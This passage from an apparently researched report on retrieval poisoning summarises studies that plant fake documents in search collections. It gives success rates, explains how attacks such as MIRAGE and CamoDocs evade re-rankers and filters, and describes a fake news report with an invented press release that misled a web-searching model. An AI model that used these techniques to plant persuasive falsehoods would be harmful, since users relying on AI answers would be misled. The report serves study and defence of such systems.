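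PoisonedRAG requires the attacker to know the question in advance. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Its program rewrites a real document around a false claim and predicts what different kinds of readers might ask. It then revises the text repeatedly to make it easier to find and more convincing. The program does not query the system under attack at any stage.

In each of 1,000 trials per collection, they added one such document and asked a question that the program had not seen. The published success rates count only the trials in which the search returned the fake. The last column below multiplies each success rate by how often the search returned the fake, giving the share of all questions that the system answered wrongly because of it.

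| Collection | Documents | Search returned the fake | Fake misled the model, if returned | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical literature | 40,100 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| Financial reports | 2,110 | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| News events | 3,110 | 100.0% | 74.8% | 74.8% |

The attack was least effective on the biomedical collection, which is the largest and the most like a scholarly index. Even there, one document was enough to change the answer more than half the time. Each document in this test concerned a single fact, though, and when one document had to mislead the system about all the main claims of the original, overall success fell to between 16% and 19%.

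The rewriting is cheap because the program can use a free model with four billion parameters. Fakes made this way misled the system in 69% of the cases where it found them, only nine percentage points below the result with a model 30 times as large.

Increasing the number of documents with the correct answer in the biomedical collection from one to five reduced how often the fake misled the model, from 78.3% to 63.0% of the cases where the search returned it. The extra documents were variants of the same correct source. Independent studies that reached the same conclusion by different methods might be more persuasive, but the experiment did not include any.

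### Whether invented authorities help

MIRAGE's revision step adds signs of credibility, such as precise figures and the names of journals and institutions. Rewarding the program for producing fakes that mislead a model, as well as fakes that are easy to find, raised its success rate from 61.4% to 78.3% in cases where the search returned the fake. That reward can change the argument, wording and invented details together, so the gain can't be attributed to the signs of credibility alone.

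Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, came closer to isolating them. Their fake texts describe an established fact as outdated and attribute the false replacement to a list of invented or misrepresented institutions. Varying the number of institutions between 5 and 25 made little difference. The researchers did not test a version with no institutions, so the first few names could still matter a lot.

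Chen and colleagues also tested two false news reports on GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model that could search the web. One report contradicted Reuters about who had been injured in a plane crash and cited a nonexistent government press release. The model detected the conflict but favored the false report, partly because that report appeared to rely on official sources, and treated Reuters' version as an early account.

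This is credibility laundering through a non-existent reference, and it worked on a capable model. However, the researchers supplied the page as a possible search result, so the model didn't have to find it. They also describe only two cases, both involving a fake news site, so a false paper might be more or less effective.

### What a repository would have to provide

The company with the coating would need several things that the laboratory tests take for granted.

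| What the tests assume | How likely this is for a self-deposit |
|---|---|
| The document is in the collection | Uploading is easy, but an index still has to copy the record |
| The attacker knows the question, or has a real document that answers it | Easy for a company promoting a product |
| The search ranks the document near the top | Easier for a new name, harder for a crowded subject |
| The document stays there | The repository may remove it, though copies can survive |

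In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the first assumption, that the attacker can add documents to the database, which they make so that they can study the attack in isolation. Lu's team leaves open whether any real system would allow this.

Whether a document planted in an open repository gets indexed depends on the index. OpenAlex's rules would let a new Zenodo record into its core collection. But Semantic Scholar had none of the 1,655 suspect records in May 2026, so an attack on Asta, which relies on that index, would have failed at the indexing stage however persuasive the papers were.

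The size of the collection also matters. For one set of questions, Lu and colleagues searched 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 poisoned ones, so nearly half of the collection was poisoned. Every search returned at least one poisoned document, and the attack succeeded for 86% to 91% of questions. With another set of questions and 9,139 genuine passages, it succeeded for 61% to 63%. The questions differed too, so size may not explain the whole drop. Both collections are tiny compared with the more than 12 million papers in Asta's full-text index.

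Other tests are more realistic in this respect. Jung's team injected 1,000 documents into collections where they made up 0.011% to 0.037% of the total. That still meant ten documents per question, all injected at once. A company could upload ten papers about its coating, but a moderator would more easily notice ten papers from one account making the same claim.

The collections in these experiments seldom include much information about a document's source. A scholarly search system may have the journal, date and authors, and could use them to detect a fake. But models tend to favour familiar journals, so the same information could also help a fake that uses a hijacked journal's name.

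### Defences and the attacks that weakened them

A re-ranker like Asta's can stop some of these attacks. Yang, Liang and colleagues trained one on ordinary documents, with no examples of poisoning. They also attached the question to every candidate document, so that repeating it gave the fakes no advantage. This cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8%, and another attack's from 85.8% to 3.0%. Accuracy without an attack also improved slightly.

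They then designed an attack whose text reads more like a coherent answer. It succeeded 63.0% of the time without access to the re-ranker, and 72.2% when the attacker could use the re-ranker to adjust the text. A re-ranker did very little against MIRAGE, which doesn't depend on repeating one question. MIRAGE's overall success on the biomedical collection fell from 59.3% to 56.6%.

The table compares other defences. The figures are attack success rates unless labelled otherwise, and the last row covers only cases in which the search returned the fake.

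| Defence | Older attacks | Newer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, which draws on each document separately before combining the results (Yang and colleagues) | PoisonedRAG: 34.8% → 28.8% | 72.2% → 69.2% |
| TrustRAG, which removes suspicious clusters and documents that conflict with the model's knowledge (Yang and colleagues) | PoisonedRAG: 34.8% → 21.8% | 72.2% → 48.0% |
| Removing documents that nearly repeat the user's question (Jung and colleagues) | Three attacks: below 12% | CamoDocs avoids repeating the question |
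| Asking a language model to spot poisoned documents (Chen and colleagues) | Caught every fake from two attacks that leave garbled text | Caught 2.6% of MIRAGE's fakes |
| Rewriting documents before the model reads them (Chen and colleagues) | PoisonedRAG: 56.3% → 56.2% | MIRAGE: 78.3% → 74.4% |

RobustRAG and TrustRAG were added to a system that already had the re-ranker, and they made it much slower. A hundred questions took 3.4 minutes without either, 16.8 minutes with TrustRAG and 25.3 minutes with RobustRAG.

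Results depend on how obvious the fakes are. Garbled text or a question copied word for word is easy to detect, but researchers who know about a filter can write documents without those signs. CamoDocs mixes false passages with accurate ones and makes the fakes less alike so they don't cluster. Averaged over seven defences, it succeeded 61.8% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Both are small models, and most of the other results come from small or older ones, so the rates may differ for the strongest current systems.

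Giving the model more documents to read was not an effective defence in the MIRAGE test, even though the extra documents were mostly genuine. Increasing the number from 5 to 20 reduced the share of returned fakes that misled the model from 78.3% to 62.8%, but the search also returned the fake more often, in 95.1% of cases instead of 75.7%. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate for the attack of 59.7% with 20 documents, compared with 59.3% with 5.

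TrustRAG was the strongest defence in Jung's tests, but it has a serious drawback for research questions. Jung and colleagues tried it on NeoQA, a benchmark about fictional events that a model can't already know. Even with no attack, TrustRAG removed 91.5% of the retrieved documents, and the system's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. By contrast, in Yang's tests on older general-knowledge questions, it raised accuracy under several attacks. A model can use its own knowledge to reject a false answer about a well-known film, but not one about last month's experiment, which is often what a researcher is searching for.

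All of these defences examine the text or compare it with other text. The Vasquez paper's weakest points are outside the text: its journal doesn't exist, its author has no history, and its publication date is five years before its DOI registration. Checking these details would catch a lazy poisoner, however well the paper reads. A more careful one could leave the journal field blank and give the true date, making the paper look like any other preprint by an unknown author. The remaining check is whether anyone has repeated the experiment, but nobody has done this for most new papers.

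### Whether anyone has done this

No published investigation appears to have shown a state or a company using scholarly deposits to change AI systems' answers. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys many attacks on the evidence that AI systems retrieve, including attacks on fact-checking systems. Researchers carried out the corpus poisoning it describes to test what an attacker could do.

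Propaganda on ordinary websites is better documented. The Pravda network, a large group of sites, republishes pro-Russian material in many languages, and some researchers suspect it is aimed mainly at AI systems. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found disinformation in only 5% of answers. They argue that chatbots cite these sites mostly when better sources haven't covered a subject.

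That explanation fits the Fudan study, in which an obscure invention was easier to plant than an opinion on a popular subject. It also suggests that a propagandist might use a repository by depositing a paper on a question no genuine researcher has studied. But the network's pages are news articles, and these reports contain no evidence that its operators have tried DOIs, journals or preprint servers.

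The commercial cases are closer to deliberate poisoning through scholarly-looking documents, but they don't fully match it. Companies sell placement in AI answers, and the Fudan team bought it for an invented imaging technique, but the seller used ordinary Chinese websites. Google's AI Overviews cited articles from two fake journals, though those journals apparently existed to sell citations. The owner of the Crimson Hexagonal Archive deposited work in repositories and openly invited AI crawlers, but wanting AI systems to read one's work isn't poisoning.

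The 1,655 Zenodo records also look more like padding than poisoning. A poisoner would want many papers that agree on one claim, but these cover a range of subjects in materials science and computing, and Brzozowski and Chung report no shared message. They weren't looking for one, so a few papers with a common purpose could be among the records.

An investigator could start by searching repositories for groups of recent deposits that contain the same unusual claim and benefit the same company or government. The account numbers and registration times in Zenodo's records would help show whether one person uploaded them. The investigator would also need AI answers from before and after the uploads to show an effect, preferably with the later answers repeating a detail found only in those deposits. Proving intent would probably take further evidence, such as a payment, an internal document or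 an admission. Without it, a poisoning campaign could be hard to distinguish from a company uploading several bad papers about a product it sincerely believes in.
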